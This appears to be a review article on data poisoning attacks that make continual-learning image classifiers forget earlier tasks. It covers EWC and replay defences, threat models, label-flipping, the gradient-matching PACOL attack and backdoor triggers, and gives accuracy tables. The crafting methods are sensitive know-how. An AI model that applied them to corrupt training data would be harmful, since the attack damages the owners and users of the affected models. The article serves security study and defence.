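# Data Poisoning That Makes Continual Learners Forget

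## How models learn tasks in sequence and why they forget

In continual learning, one model is trained on a sequence of tasks, usually without full access to the data from earlier ones. Neural networks trained this way are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on later tasks sharply reduces accuracy on earlier ones. In data poisoning, someone alters training data to make the finished model behave in a certain way. When a model keeps learning from data that its owner does not fully control, an attacker who can change some of the later data may be able to make the model lose an earlier ability, give wrong answers about an earlier task when a hidden pattern appears, or learn the next tasks badly.

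People accept the risk of forgetting because retraining on all the data is expensive. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi report in their review of the field, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), that when relevant new data arrive after a long training run, a quick update on the new data alone does not work, and companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on everything. Sometimes even retraining is impossible, because the old data may be unrecorded, proprietary or too cumbersome to use again, as Li and Hoiem point out in *Learning without Forgetting* (2016).

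### Why new training overwrites old

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, often millions of numbers. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, which measures error on the training examples. At each step, the training algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. During the second task, the algorithm uses only that task's loss to adjust the parameters, but the same parameters also store what the network learned from the first task.

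Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, reduce the conflict to the sign of one number. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new task's loss and $g_k$ the gradient of the loss on an earlier task $k$, both at the current parameters $\theta$. A small step of size $\eta$ against $g$ changes the old loss by roughly

$$L_k(\theta - \eta g) - L_k(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle g, g_k\rangle .$$

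When the inner product $\langle g, g_k\rangle$ of the new task's gradient and the old task's gradient is positive, the step helps both tasks. When it is negative, the step that improves the new task damages the old one, and many such steps add up to catastrophic forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method keeps some old examples, computes $g_k$ from them, and replaces $g$ with the nearest direction that does not conflict with $g_k$. A learner that has kept nothing from the old task cannot compute $g_k$, so it cannot detect the conflict directly.

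In 1986 Hinton and colleagues expected that the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. But when McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, trained simple networks on one set of data and then another, they found drastic forgetting after even a little training on the second set. The same network can learn both tasks if it sees examples of them mixed together, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

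Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, illustrate forgetting with a loss landscape over two parameters. Training on the first task brings the network to a low point of the first loss. Training on the second task then takes the shortest way down the second loss, which raises the first loss, even though another end point is low for both. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, argue that such shared low points are likely in large networks, because many parameter settings perform equally well and one of them probably lies near the old solution. However, nothing in the second loss steers training toward that setting. An attacker can therefore cause forgetting by supplying data whose gradients move the parameters toward higher loss on the first task, without having to exhaust the network's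 capacity.

Holding every parameter near its old value reduces forgetting but leaves the network little freedom to learn. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues penalized changes to all parameters equally, the network kept much more of the first task but could not learn the second properly. Stability is the ability to keep old knowledge and plasticity is the ability to acquire new knowledge, and most methods that increase one reduce the other. An average score does not show this trade-off, because a model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with the scores reversed.

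### Three settings

How hard it is to avoid forgetting depends on what the model can know at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings and illustrates them with Split MNIST. This toy problem splits a standard collection of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, so the model might see 0s and 1s first, then 2s and 3s, and so on.

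In task-incremental learning, the model is always told which task it faces. Given an image of a 2 and told that it belongs to the second task, the model only has to choose between 2 and 3. In domain-incremental learning, the question stays the same but the kind of input changes, and the model isn't told which task an image comes from. It must decide whether the 2 is even or odd, after training on one pair of digits at a time. In class-incremental learning, the model must choose among all the classes it has seen. For the same image, that means all ten digits, including pairs such as 1 and 2 that never appeared in the same task.

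Poisoning papers don't always use these names in the usual sense. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) uses "task-incremental" for a setting in which the model predicts an image's original class without a task label, which is closer to what is usually called class-incremental learning.

### Protection by penalty

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, is the best-known regularization-based method, meaning one that penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. While the network learns a new task, EWC minimizes

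$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2 .$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $\theta_i$ is the current value of parameter $i$, $\theta_i^*$ is its value at the end of the old task, and $F_i$ is its estimated importance for that task. A larger $\lambda$ gives more stability and less plasticity. Kirkpatrick and colleagues write $\lambda/2$, which only rescales it, and compare the penalty to a spring that ties each parameter to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important parameters. If one parameter has importance 10 and another 0.1, moving each by 0.5 adds $2.5\lambda$ to the loss for the first and $0.025\lambda$ for the second, so training mostly changes the second parameter.

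The importance $F_i$ comes from the Fisher information. The learner runs through the old task's data once more, measures how strongly the log-probability of the model's answers responds to a small change in parameter $i$, and averages the square of that response. The Bayesian justification is that the probability distribution over parameters given the old data contains everything those data taught, so the new task should start from that distribution. Nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve centred on $\theta^*$, with a separate width for each parameter.

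That substitution makes the method vulnerable because, once the learner has discarded the old data, the penalty is the only term in the objective that represents the old task. The penalty ignores interactions between parameters and describes the old loss only near $\theta^*$. A parameter change that incurs only a small penalty may therefore still harm performance on the old task.

EWC reduces forgetting on ordinary data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of MNIST tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order, and EWC kept accuracy high on the old tasks while the network learned the new ones. They also used EWC to train an agent on ten Atari games in turn, and it learned to play several. With plain training, the agent's combined score stayed below one, on a scale where ten means human level at every game. In a replication also called *Overcoming catastrophic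 forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed on shuffled and rotated digits that networks trained with EWC forget much less than networks given plain training, but learn new tasks slightly less well.

Other methods keep the idea of a penalty and change what it measures:

- Synaptic intelligence (SI), from Zenke and colleagues, estimates a parameter's importance during training itself, by adding up how much each of its movements lowered the loss.
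- Memory aware synapses (MAS), which Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues introduced in *Memory Aware Synapses* (2017), measures how sensitive the model's output is to each parameter, and so needs no labels.
- Learning without forgetting (LwF), from Li and Hoiem, records the old model's answers on the new task's images and penalizes the updated model for departing from them.

LwF therefore preserves old behaviour only on new images. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that this may work less well when the new images differ greatly from the old ones. Anyone who alters the new images also alters the inputs LwF uses to preserve old behaviour.

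### Protection by replay

A more direct method, replay, mixes examples of earlier tasks into the training on a new one. In its simplest form, experience replay, the learner keeps a small store of old examples and adds their loss to the loss on the new data. Each training step then includes the gradient of the old task, or an estimate of it. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019) found that even a very small store gave better results than the more elaborate methods of the day. In those experiments, repeated training on the same few examples did not make the network do poorly on the rest of the old task, apparently because the new tasks' data kept it from fitting the stored examples too closely. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) applied the same mixture to agents that learn from rewards, using fresh experience for plasticity and replayed experience for stability.

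iCaRL, a method for class-incremental learning by Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), is more selective about what it stores. It has a fixed budget of $K$ images, so after $t$ classes each class gets $K/t$ of them. The learner picks them one at a time so that their average, in the network's internal representation, stays as close as possible to the average of the whole class. During training it combines the stored images with the new ones and also penalizes changes in the network's outputs for old classes. To classify an image, iCaRL compares its representation with the average of each class's stored images and chooses the nearest.

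Generative replay trains a second network, the generator, to imitate past examples when storage limits or privacy concerns prevent keeping the real ones. In *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017), the generator produces inputs that resemble those of all earlier tasks, and the previous version of the classifier labels them. The new classifier then trains on a mixture of these and the real new data. The generator must also learn continually, training on its own imitations and the new inputs, so its errors can carry over from one task to the next.

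The 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues shows how much the choice of method depends on the setting. The figures are final accuracy in percent, averaged over all tasks. The last column is for Split CIFAR-100, which divides small colour photographs of 100 kinds of object into ten tasks. Experience replay and iCaRL could store 100 images per class.

| Method | Split MNIST, task-incremental | Split MNIST, domain-incremental | Split MNIST, class-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
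|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 8.2 |
| SI | 99.2 | 66.9 | 21.2 | 8.1 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 25.6 |
| Generative replay | 99.5 | 95.6 | 90.4 | 9.7 |
| Experience replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 37.6 |
| iCaRL | not tested | not tested | 92.5 | 37.8 |
| All data at once | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 49.8 |

Plain training ends at about 20% accuracy in the class-incremental version of Split MNIST, the score of a network that recognizes the last two digits perfectly and none of the other eight. EWC and SI barely improve on that. The likely reason, according to van de Ven and colleagues, is that preserving the network's ability to tell 0 from 1 while it learns to tell 2 from 3 does not teach it to tell 1 from 2. Replay does teach this, because it puts old and new classes into the same training batch. Generative replay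 scores slightly higher than experience replay on digits but nearly collapses on photographs, which are much harder to generate.

The table also shows why the baseline matters when assessing an attack. A class-incremental learner that relies on EWC alone forgets almost everything even without an attack, so an attack that "destroys" its old knowledge proves little. Informative tests start with a learner that remembers well when it isn't attacked.

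### What poisoning adds

Poisoning happens during training, whereas an evasion attack alters an input to cause a trained model to make an error. Liu and Ditzler cite work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could poison web-scale datasets for less than 60 dollars.

The crudest form of data poisoning is label flipping, in which the attacker gives training examples the wrong labels, such as labeling a picture of a 3 as an 8. A person who looks through the data may well spot this. To avoid detection, clean-label poisoning alters the inputs but keeps their correct labels. The changes are usually limited, for example to at most $\epsilon$ per pixel, so that the 3 still looks like a 3. A backdoor trigger is a pattern, such as a faint mark in one corner, that the attacker adds to some training inputs along with a chosen wrong label. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs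 but gives the attacker's answer when the pattern appears. In a continual learner, the attacker can change the training data of one task, called the poisoned task, to make the model forget an earlier one, called the target task.

All of these fit one mathematical form. Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023), in *BrainWash*, describe poisoning as a two-level problem, with the attacker's choice on the outside and the victim's training on the inside. If $\delta$ stands for the changes to the data, the general version reads

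$$\max_{\delta}\; A\big(\tilde\theta(\delta)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde\theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, L_{\text{victim}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{new}}, \delta), \qquad \delta \text{ within the allowed limits.}$$

The second expression describes the victim's training on the altered data, which yields parameters $\tilde\theta(\delta)$. The attacker's objective $A$ scores those parameters and might be the loss on the target task. The attacker can influence the parameters only through the data, so it chooses the data by trying to anticipate what the victim's training will produce.

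In ordinary training, the victim's data usually include many clean examples of the ability under attack, which counteract the poisoned ones. In continual learning, most or all of those clean examples are gone. The defence in $L_{\text{victim}}$ is then a penalty such as EWC's or a store of replayed examples, and some learners have no defence. Researchers have published attacks on both kinds of defence. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026), for example, attacks iCaRL.

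Attackers cannot solve the two-level problem exactly for deep networks, because they would have to trace how a change in each pixel affects $A$ through every step of the victim's training. Instead, they approximate the solution, for instance by considering only the next one or few training steps, and often without knowing which method the victim uses. A failed attack in an experiment is therefore weak evidence of safety, since a better approximation might still find damaging data.

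### Measuring what a model has lost

The usual measure of forgetting is backward transfer (BWT), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined. After each task the experimenter tests the model on every task and writes $R_{j,i}$ for the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $j$. With $T$ tasks in all,

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\big).$$

Each term in backward transfer (BWT) compares the model's final accuracy on a task with its accuracy just after learning that task. Suppose a model reaches 90% on one task and 80% on a second, then falls to 70% and 75% after learning a third. The changes are −20 and −5 points, so BWT is their average, −12.5 points. BWT excludes the last task because the model has had no chance to forget it. A positive value would mean that later training improved average accuracy on the earlier tasks.

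BWT can mislead when it is reported without accuracies. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on twenty tasks of rotated digits, with a single pass through the data. Plain training had a BWT of −8 points and EWC −19, even though EWC's average final accuracy was slightly higher, at 55% against 53%. These figures imply that the plain network had less to forget, because its accuracy just after learning each task averaged only about 61%, against about 73% for EWC. With five passes, plain training had the worse BWT, at −40 points against −11 for EWC.

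Some forgetting happens without any attacker, so the effect of poisoning is measured by the difference in backward transfer (BWT) between a poisoned run and a clean one. Because BWT is an average over earlier tasks, it can understate an attack on a single task. If a model has nine earlier tasks and the attacker lowers accuracy on one of them by 45 points, BWT falls by only 5. A backdoor may not change BWT at all, because the test images do not contain the trigger.

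## Deciding what the attacker can see and change

Two attacks can cause the same drop in backward transfer (BWT) but pose very different risks if one requires a copy of the model and the other requires only a few hundred altered images. A threat model states what the attacker knows, what they can alter and what result they want. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) compares the threat models of earlier attacks. The table below corrects that comparison against the original papers and adds work from 2026.

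### What the attacker can see

The model's weights are the most useful thing for the attacker to have, because they let the attacker compute gradients and simulate the victim's next training steps. *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who has the weights from before the new task and the training data of every task. Abbasi and colleagues assume an attacker with less access, who has the weights and the newest task's data but nothing from earlier tasks, and who uses the weights to reconstruct rough substitutes for the missing examples. This attacker also doesn't know which continual learning method the victim uses, whereas Han and colleagues simulate the victim's training with the victim's own penalty.

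An attacker without the model's weights can train a stand-in, called a surrogate model, and hope that data that damages the surrogate will also damage the real model. *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* (Kang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) uses this approach. Liu and Ditzler tested three levels of access: white-box, where the attacker has the weights; gray-box, where the attacker knows only the network's architecture; and black-box, where the attacker knows neither. Even their black-box attacker has some examples from the target task.

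Access to future data matters when the attacker wants to stop the model from learning something new. Kluss and Bunzel state that their attacker needs the data from one task, at least one label from another and, for four of their six attacks, the model. But three of the six also use images from the upcoming task, so this understates what the attacker needs. An attacker could get those images when the model's purpose is public and somebody has already collected the next batch of data.

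### What the attacker can change

In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) trained a model on five tasks and compared attackers who poison the last four, the last two or only the last. Kang and colleagues poisoned every task as it arrived. In *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026), a defence paper, the attacker alters a small part of every task's data.

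In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) formally classify attacks partly by the number of poisoned tasks. An attack that poisons $K$ of $T$ tasks is "frequent" when $K$ grows in proportion to $T$ and "infrequent" when $K$ stays below a fixed limit. A budget $M$ caps the expected squared size of each alteration, and the attack is "bounded" when $M$ grows more slowly than $T$. Hu and Duan also distinguish alterations that shift the data in a consistent direction from those that only add noise averaging to zero.

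Some attackers can change labels, while others can change only inputs. For example, an attacker who supplies images for somebody else to label has no direct control over the labels. One of Kluss and Bunzel's attacks changes only the images but still produces mislabelled examples, because it swaps them so that a picture of a 9 appears under the label 2. This isn't clean-label poisoning, which requires each label to fit its picture.

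A backdoor attacker also needs access after training, to put the trigger on the inputs that the model classifies. Kang and colleagues consider this generally impossible in continual learning. They use triggers only in the training data, and their attack makes the model fail on ordinary test images. *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022) keeps the trigger at test time but makes it invisible to the eye.

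Whether the attacker cares about accuracy on the new task depends on what the victim checks. Han and colleagues note that an owner who has discarded the old data can measure only the new task, so poor accuracy on it would expose the attack. Kang and colleagues add that by the time the forgetting shows, the owner no longer has the poisoned task's data to inspect. Pawlak and colleagues do not try to preserve accuracy on genuine images from the poisoned task. Their attacker can still go unnoticed, because the owner would normally take validation images from the same poisoned delivery, and the model does reasonably well on those.

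### The published attacks compared

"New task" in the last column means the task whose data the attacker alters.

| Attack | Has the weights | Needs from other tasks | Tasks altered | What changes | Trigger at test time | New task must be learned well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umer and colleagues | no | nothing | 1, 2 or 4 of 5 | inputs and labels | yes | yes |
| Liu and Ditzler, altered inputs | in one of three versions | examples of the target task | 2 of 5 | inputs | no | not an explicit goal |
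| Liu and Ditzler, flipped labels | no | examples of the target task | 2 of 5 | labels | no | not an explicit goal |
| Han and colleagues | yes | all earlier data | 1 | inputs | no | yes |
| Kang and colleagues | no | earlier tasks, seen as they arrived | every task | inputs and labels | no | yes |
| Abbasi and colleagues | yes | nothing | 1 | inputs | no | in one of two versions |
| Pawlak and colleagues | no | nothing | 1 | inputs | no | no |
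| Kluss and Bunzel, exchanged labels | no | a label | 1 | labels | no | no |
| Kluss and Bunzel, exchanged images | no | images of a later task | 1 | images, which makes the labels wrong | no | no |
| Kluss and Bunzel, four gradient-based attacks | yes, or an extracted copy | a label; two of the four also need a later task's images | 1 | inputs | no | no |
| Hu and Duan | yes | nothing | from a few to a fixed share | inputs, labels or both | no | no |

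Several entries differ from those of Pawlak and colleagues, mostly because their column for data access has only the values "single" and "multiple" and doesn't separate reading data from altering them. They mark Han and colleagues as "multiple", but that attacker reads data from multiple tasks and alters only the newest. They also mark Umer and colleagues as "multiple", although poisoning the last task alone was enough for that attack. They mark Kang and colleagues as "single", although that attack poisons every task. Pawlak and colleagues also list access to the model as a requirement for Liu and Ditzler's attack, but only the white-box version needs it. They give the same entries to *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (Li and Ditzler, 2022), which Liu and Ditzler build on.

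These corrections weaken Pawlak and colleagues' claim that their threat model is the most constrained so far. Umer and colleagues had already damaged a model by poisoning one task without access to the weights. That earlier attacker needed wrong labels and a trigger at test time, and the newer one needs neither. But the newer attacker has to alter roughly half of a task's images or more to do much damage, while the earlier one altered only 1%.

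### How to count the poisoned share

Papers on ordinary training usually give the poisoned share of the whole training set. That number is misleading in continual learning, because the model doesn't see the whole training set at once. Suppose the poisoned task has $n$ examples, all tasks together have $N$, and the attacker alters $m$. Three different rates describe the same attack:

$$\text{share of all data} = \frac{m}{N}, \qquad \text{share of the task} = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad \text{share of the current training signal} = r\,\frac{m}{n}.$$

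Here $r$ is the weight that the learner gives to new data relative to replayed data. Without replay, $r = 1$. Abbasi and colleagues split a dataset into five equal tasks and altered every image in the last one, so all the images that the model trained on at that stage were poisoned, although the reported injection rate is 20%. With generative replay, $r$ is typically $1/t$ at task $t$, according to Liu and Ditzler. The same attack on the fifth task would then supply a fifth of the training signal, if the replayed examples are clean. The 20% figure is therefore fairly accurate for a replay learner, but it badly understates the exposure of a learner that relies on a penalty such as EWC's.

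Pawlak and colleagues consider a company that keeps updating its model with data from several providers. No single provider would account for much of the data if the company trained on everything at once, but when it trains in stages, one provider's delivery may be an entire small task. That provider can then control the whole task, even if it has never seen the model and doesn't know when the company will use the data. Many standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the training data is bad, which is not true when a malicious provider supplies a whole task.

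Attacks with similar overall poisoning rates can also differ greatly. Pawlak and colleagues express their rates as shares of all the data, of which the poisoned task makes up 10%. They found that poisoning 5% worked much better than poisoning 4%. Poisoning 5% covers every image in half of the task's classes, while poisoning 4% leaves a fifth of the images in those classes clean, so the model still has genuine examples of every class to learn from.

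Abbasi and colleagues ran another test with twenty tasks and poisoned every image in the tenth, fifteenth or twentieth. By their count, the poisoning rate fell from 10% to 5% as the poisoned task came later, and they attribute the attack's weaker effect at later stages to this fall. But in all three cases, the model trained only on poisoned images during the poisoned task. A network that has already learned nineteen tasks under a penalty may be harder to change, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

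Papers also define "poisoned" differently. Kang and colleagues give a poison ratio of 25% for their main experiments, but this counts only the images that carry both a trigger and a wrong label. Another 15% carry a trigger and keep their correct label, so the attacker alters 40% of each task. Umer and colleagues inserted 1% poisoned data into one of five tasks, which is about 0.2% of all the data.

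### Control runs

A poisoned model's accuracy on old tasks is hard to interpret without comparison runs, each of which removes a different innocent explanation.

A **clean training** run measures the forgetting that happens without an attacker. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, EWC had only 43% accuracy on the first task after clean training and 38% after the attack, so the attack did not cause most of the loss. Repeating both runs with different random seeds shows whether a gap of a few points could be due to chance. Liu and Ditzler used ten runs for each condition, as did Kluss and Bunzel.

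A run with random noise of the same size as the attack's alterations tests whether the attacker's optimization matters or whether any corruption of the new images would have the same effect. When Abbasi and colleagues attacked EWC on CIFAR-100 with their larger alterations, BWT fell from −5.2 points to −29.1, while random noise alone lowered it to −12.2. With Riemannian Walk, another regularization-based method, noise lowered BWT to −25.5 points, which was worse than one version of the attack (−21.6) but not as bad as a second (−32.5). Han and colleagues also included a noise run. Liu and Ditzler, and Kluss and Bunzel, compared their attacks with clean training but not with random noise.

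The noise in both runs is of "equal size" only in the largest change allowed per pixel, $\epsilon$. Noise spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ has a root-mean-square size of $\epsilon/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.58$\epsilon$. An optimized alteration that pushes most pixels to the limit is up to 1.7 times as large by this measure. A stricter control would change every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down at random.

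In **joint training**, the experimenter trains a model on all tasks at once, including the same poisoned images. If the other tasks suffer just as much as they do when the model learns them in sequence, the attack is ordinary data poisoning, and learning in sequence is not the cause. Pawlak and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 by blurring the images of one class in the third task. With learning without forgetting (LwF), final accuracy on the earlier tasks fell from 62.3% to 43.8%, while under joint training it rose from 93.4% to 93.8%. This is good evidence that training in sequence caused the damage. Liu and Ditzler write that label flipping hurts continual learners more than ordinary ones, but all the models compared in their tables learned in sequence.

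Backdoor attacks need further controls. Umer and colleagues tested a clean model on clean images, a poisoned model on clean images, and the poisoned model on a mixture in which some images carried the trigger. The second test matters most for measuring forgetting. When the attacker had poisoned only the last task, accuracy on clean images of the first shuffled-digit task was 98.1%, slightly above the clean model's 97.8%, so the model showed no forgetting of that task. They did not test a clean model on images with the trigger, which would show whether the trigger, a small gray square, causes errors even without poisoning.

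### How realistic the attacker should be

Researchers often justify their own threat model by calling another one unrealistic. Umer and colleagues object to attackers who have the model's parameters. Kang and colleagues object to attackers who tamper with test inputs, as Umer and colleagues' attacker does. Pawlak and colleagues object to attackers who see the model or several tasks, which includes most of those in the table. Liu and Ditzler concede that white-box access is hard to obtain and present it as a worst case.

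How much access to give the attacker depends on what the experiment is meant to establish. An experiment meant to demonstrate a danger should assume as little access as possible, because an attacker with more access could carry out the same attack. Pawlak and colleagues are right to prefer a weak attacker for this purpose. A defence should instead assume a well-informed attacker. Hu and Duan let their attacker know the current model and data, so any protection they prove also holds against less informed attackers with the same limits on what they can alter. Their impossibility results don't necessarily extend to weaker attackers, because a weak attacker may fail even where safety against a very strong one can't be guaranteed.

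Testing only weak attackers can make a learner seem safer than it is. When Pawlak and colleagues gave the learner a store of 2,000 old examples, their attack damaged the poisoned task but barely affected the others. They warn that this result depends on an unrealistic guarantee that every stored example from earlier tasks is clean, which holds because the attacker poisons only one task.

There is also some evidence that having the weights helps an attacker less than one might expect from the dispute. Liu and Ditzler attacked a generative replay learner on Split MNIST, poisoning 5% of the data in the last two tasks. Accuracy on the first task fell from 87.1% to 65.7% when the attacker had the weights, and to 63.7% when the attacker knew neither the weights nor the architecture. Access did help in a test on rotated digits with a variant of EWC, where accuracy fell from 64.8% to 52.3% when the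 attacker had the weights and only to 59.2% without them.

Attackers can also sometimes get the weights easily. Anyone can download the weights of an openly released model, so a white-box attacker could be any member of the public. As other routes, Kluss and Bunzel mention a malicious employee, an outside training firm, and extraction, in which an attacker builds an approximate copy of a model. For a private model that learns from many outside sources, the data supplier imagined by Pawlak and colleagues is a more natural starting point, though they acknowledge that one supplier's data could end up in several tasks, which would give the attacker more opportunities than their tests allowed.

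## Testing whether later data can erase one chosen task

An attacker may want a model to forget one earlier task but perform normally on everything else. Between 2022 and 2023, three papers tested such attacks on learners that use a penalty to limit forgetting, and one also tested an attack on generative replay.

### Why a penalty does not stop a poisoned pull

A made-up example with one parameter, which comes from none of these papers, shows how far a penalty can help. Suppose that the old task's loss is $\tfrac12\cdot 4\theta^2$, so its best parameter value is 0. The new task's loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-c)^2$, so the new data pull the parameter toward $c$. The learner adds a penalty $\tfrac12 k\theta^2$ for leaving the old optimum and minimizes

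$$\tfrac12(\theta-c)^2+\tfrac12 k\theta^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \theta=\frac{c}{1+k}.$$

Genuine data have $c=1$, and the attacker alters them so that $c=5$. The last column of the table gives the loss on genuine new-task data, even when the learner trained on poisoned data.

| Penalty strength $k$ | Training data | Final $\theta$ | Old-task loss | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | clean | 1 | 2 | 0 |
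| 4 | clean | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 4 | poisoned | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 24 | clean | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.46 |
| 24 | poisoned | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

With $k=4$, the poisoned data move the parameter to exactly where clean training without a penalty would have left it. The loss on genuine new data drops to zero, so an owner who tested only the new task on clean images would see an improvement.

Even at $k=4$, where the penalty equals the old loss exactly, a strong enough gradient from the new data will outweigh it. The penalty's gradient, $k\theta$, is also zero at the old optimum, so the penalty does not resist the first training step at all.

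A stronger penalty reduces forgetting but makes the new task harder to learn. With $k=24$, the old loss after poisoning falls back to 0.08, but the loss on the new task after clean training rises from 0.32 to 0.46. An owner who doesn't know which tasks are poisoned has to accept this tradeoff on all of them. Hu and Duan point out that an infinitely strong penalty freezes the model, which amounts to rejecting the new task.

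Unlike this attacker, a real one can't choose $c$ freely, because it may change each image only slightly. But a network has many parameters, so the attacker can look for a direction in which the penalty underestimates the harm. If the penalty had strength 1 where the old loss has curvature 4, the attacker would need only $c=2$ to raise the old loss to 2.

A stronger penalty may not always reduce the damage to old tasks, although the example suggests that it does. When Pawlak and colleagues corrupted one task's images and raised the regularization strength from 1 to 10, the relative accuracy loss grew from 3.1% to 7.1% on earlier tasks and shrank from 12.6% to 7.4% on later ones. One possible reason for the larger loss on earlier tasks is that a weakly protected learner has already forgotten much of them, which leaves less accuracy for an attack to remove.

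### Putting mislabelled old examples into new data

The most direct way to erase an old task is to teach the model wrong answers to it. In the label-flipping attack that Liu and Ditzler tested, the attacker takes examples from the target task, gives them wrong labels and mixes them into the data for a later task. The attacker picks the wrong labels at random, so the attack needs no optimization and no access to the model. If we ignore the penalty, one training step on the mixture is

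$$\theta' = \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(X_{\text{new}},Y_{\text{new}})-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(X_{\text{old}},Y_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Liu and Ditzler call the last gradient the malicious gradient. Following it makes the model better at giving wrong answers to the old task.

A small number of flipped examples can have a large effect, because the usual classification loss produces the largest gradients where the model confidently predicts a class other than the label. Suppose a model choosing between two classes gives the true class a probability $p$. For a correctly labelled image, the gradient on the gap between the two class scores has size $1-p$. For the same image with a flipped label, the gradient has size $p$ and the opposite direction. At $p=0.95$, the flipped image's gradient is therefore 19 times as large as the correct one's. A learner that relies on a penalty has no correct old examples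 to offset it.

### Getting the same effect with correct labels

Flipped examples are conspicuous. They put pictures from an old task into a delivery that shouldn't contain any, and in Liu and Ditzler's tests automatic filters generally caught more of them than of the subtler kind of poison described next. That subtler attack, PACOL, uses only images from the new task and leaves their labels correct. It relies on the fact that training responds to gradients: two sets of images with the same gradient change the model in the same way, whatever they look like. The attacker therefore alters new-task images until their gradient resembles the malicious one:

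$$\min_{X^{\text{adv}}}\; d\Big(\nabla_\theta L\big(f(X^{\text{adv}};\theta),Y_{\text{new}}\big),\;\nabla_\theta L\big(f(X_{\text{old}};\theta),Y_{\text{wrong}}\big)\Big),$$

where $f$ is the network, $X^{\text{adv}}$ are the altered images and no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. For digits, Liu and Ditzler measured the distance $d$ as the squared Euclidean distance between the two gradients. For photographs and house numbers they used the negative cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the gradients and ignores their lengths.

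A match at one setting of the parameters may not last, because the parameters change as soon as training begins. PACOL therefore repeats the matching while training a copy of the model. In each round, the attacker computes the malicious gradient at the copy's current parameters, adjusts the pixels over 40 small steps and trains the copy on the altered images. Liu and Ditzler ran 10 rounds against penalty-based learners and 15 against generative replay.

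The attacker's level of access determines which model supplies the gradients. The white-box attacker uses the victim's own parameters, but doesn't have access to the penalty's importance values or the replay generator. The gray-box and black-box attackers train a surrogate on separate examples of the target task, and the black-box surrogate has a different architecture from the victim's.

The surrogate network sometimes differed only slightly from the victim. In the black-box tests against penalty-based learners, the victim had 400 units in each of its two hidden layers and the surrogate had 100. The tests on photographs were more demanding because the victim was a ResNet and the surrogate a VGG network, which are quite distinct designs.

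### How much accuracy the target task lost

Liu and Ditzler trained each learner on five tasks and targeted the first by poisoning the last two. They tested EWC, SI and online EWC on Rotation MNIST, in which each task shows the ten digits at a different angle. Online EWC is a variant that keeps one running importance estimate instead of one for each task. They tested generative replay on Rotation MNIST, Split MNIST, Split CIFAR-10 and Split SVHN, which consists of house numbers photographed from the street. The table gives accuracy on the first task, in percent, when 1% or 5% of the data in each poisoned task was malicious. The PACOL figures are for the white-box attacker.

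| Learner and data | Clean | PACOL, 1% | PACOL, 5% | Flipped labels, 1% | Flipped labels, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, Rotation MNIST | 63.2 | 59.7 | 55.7 | 60.8 | 33.0 |
| Online EWC, Rotation MNIST | 64.8 | 62.0 | 52.3 | 54.0 | 32.4 |
| SI, Rotation MNIST | 54.5 | 52.8 | 42.4 | 44.7 | 21.4 |
| Generative replay, Rotation MNIST | 93.3 | 87.3 | 83.4 | 49.6 | 16.5 |
| Generative replay, Split MNIST | 87.1 | 71.9 | 65.7 | 22.9 | 4.3 |
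| Generative replay, Split SVHN | 71.0 | 68.8 | 59.8 | 35.5 | 14.7 |

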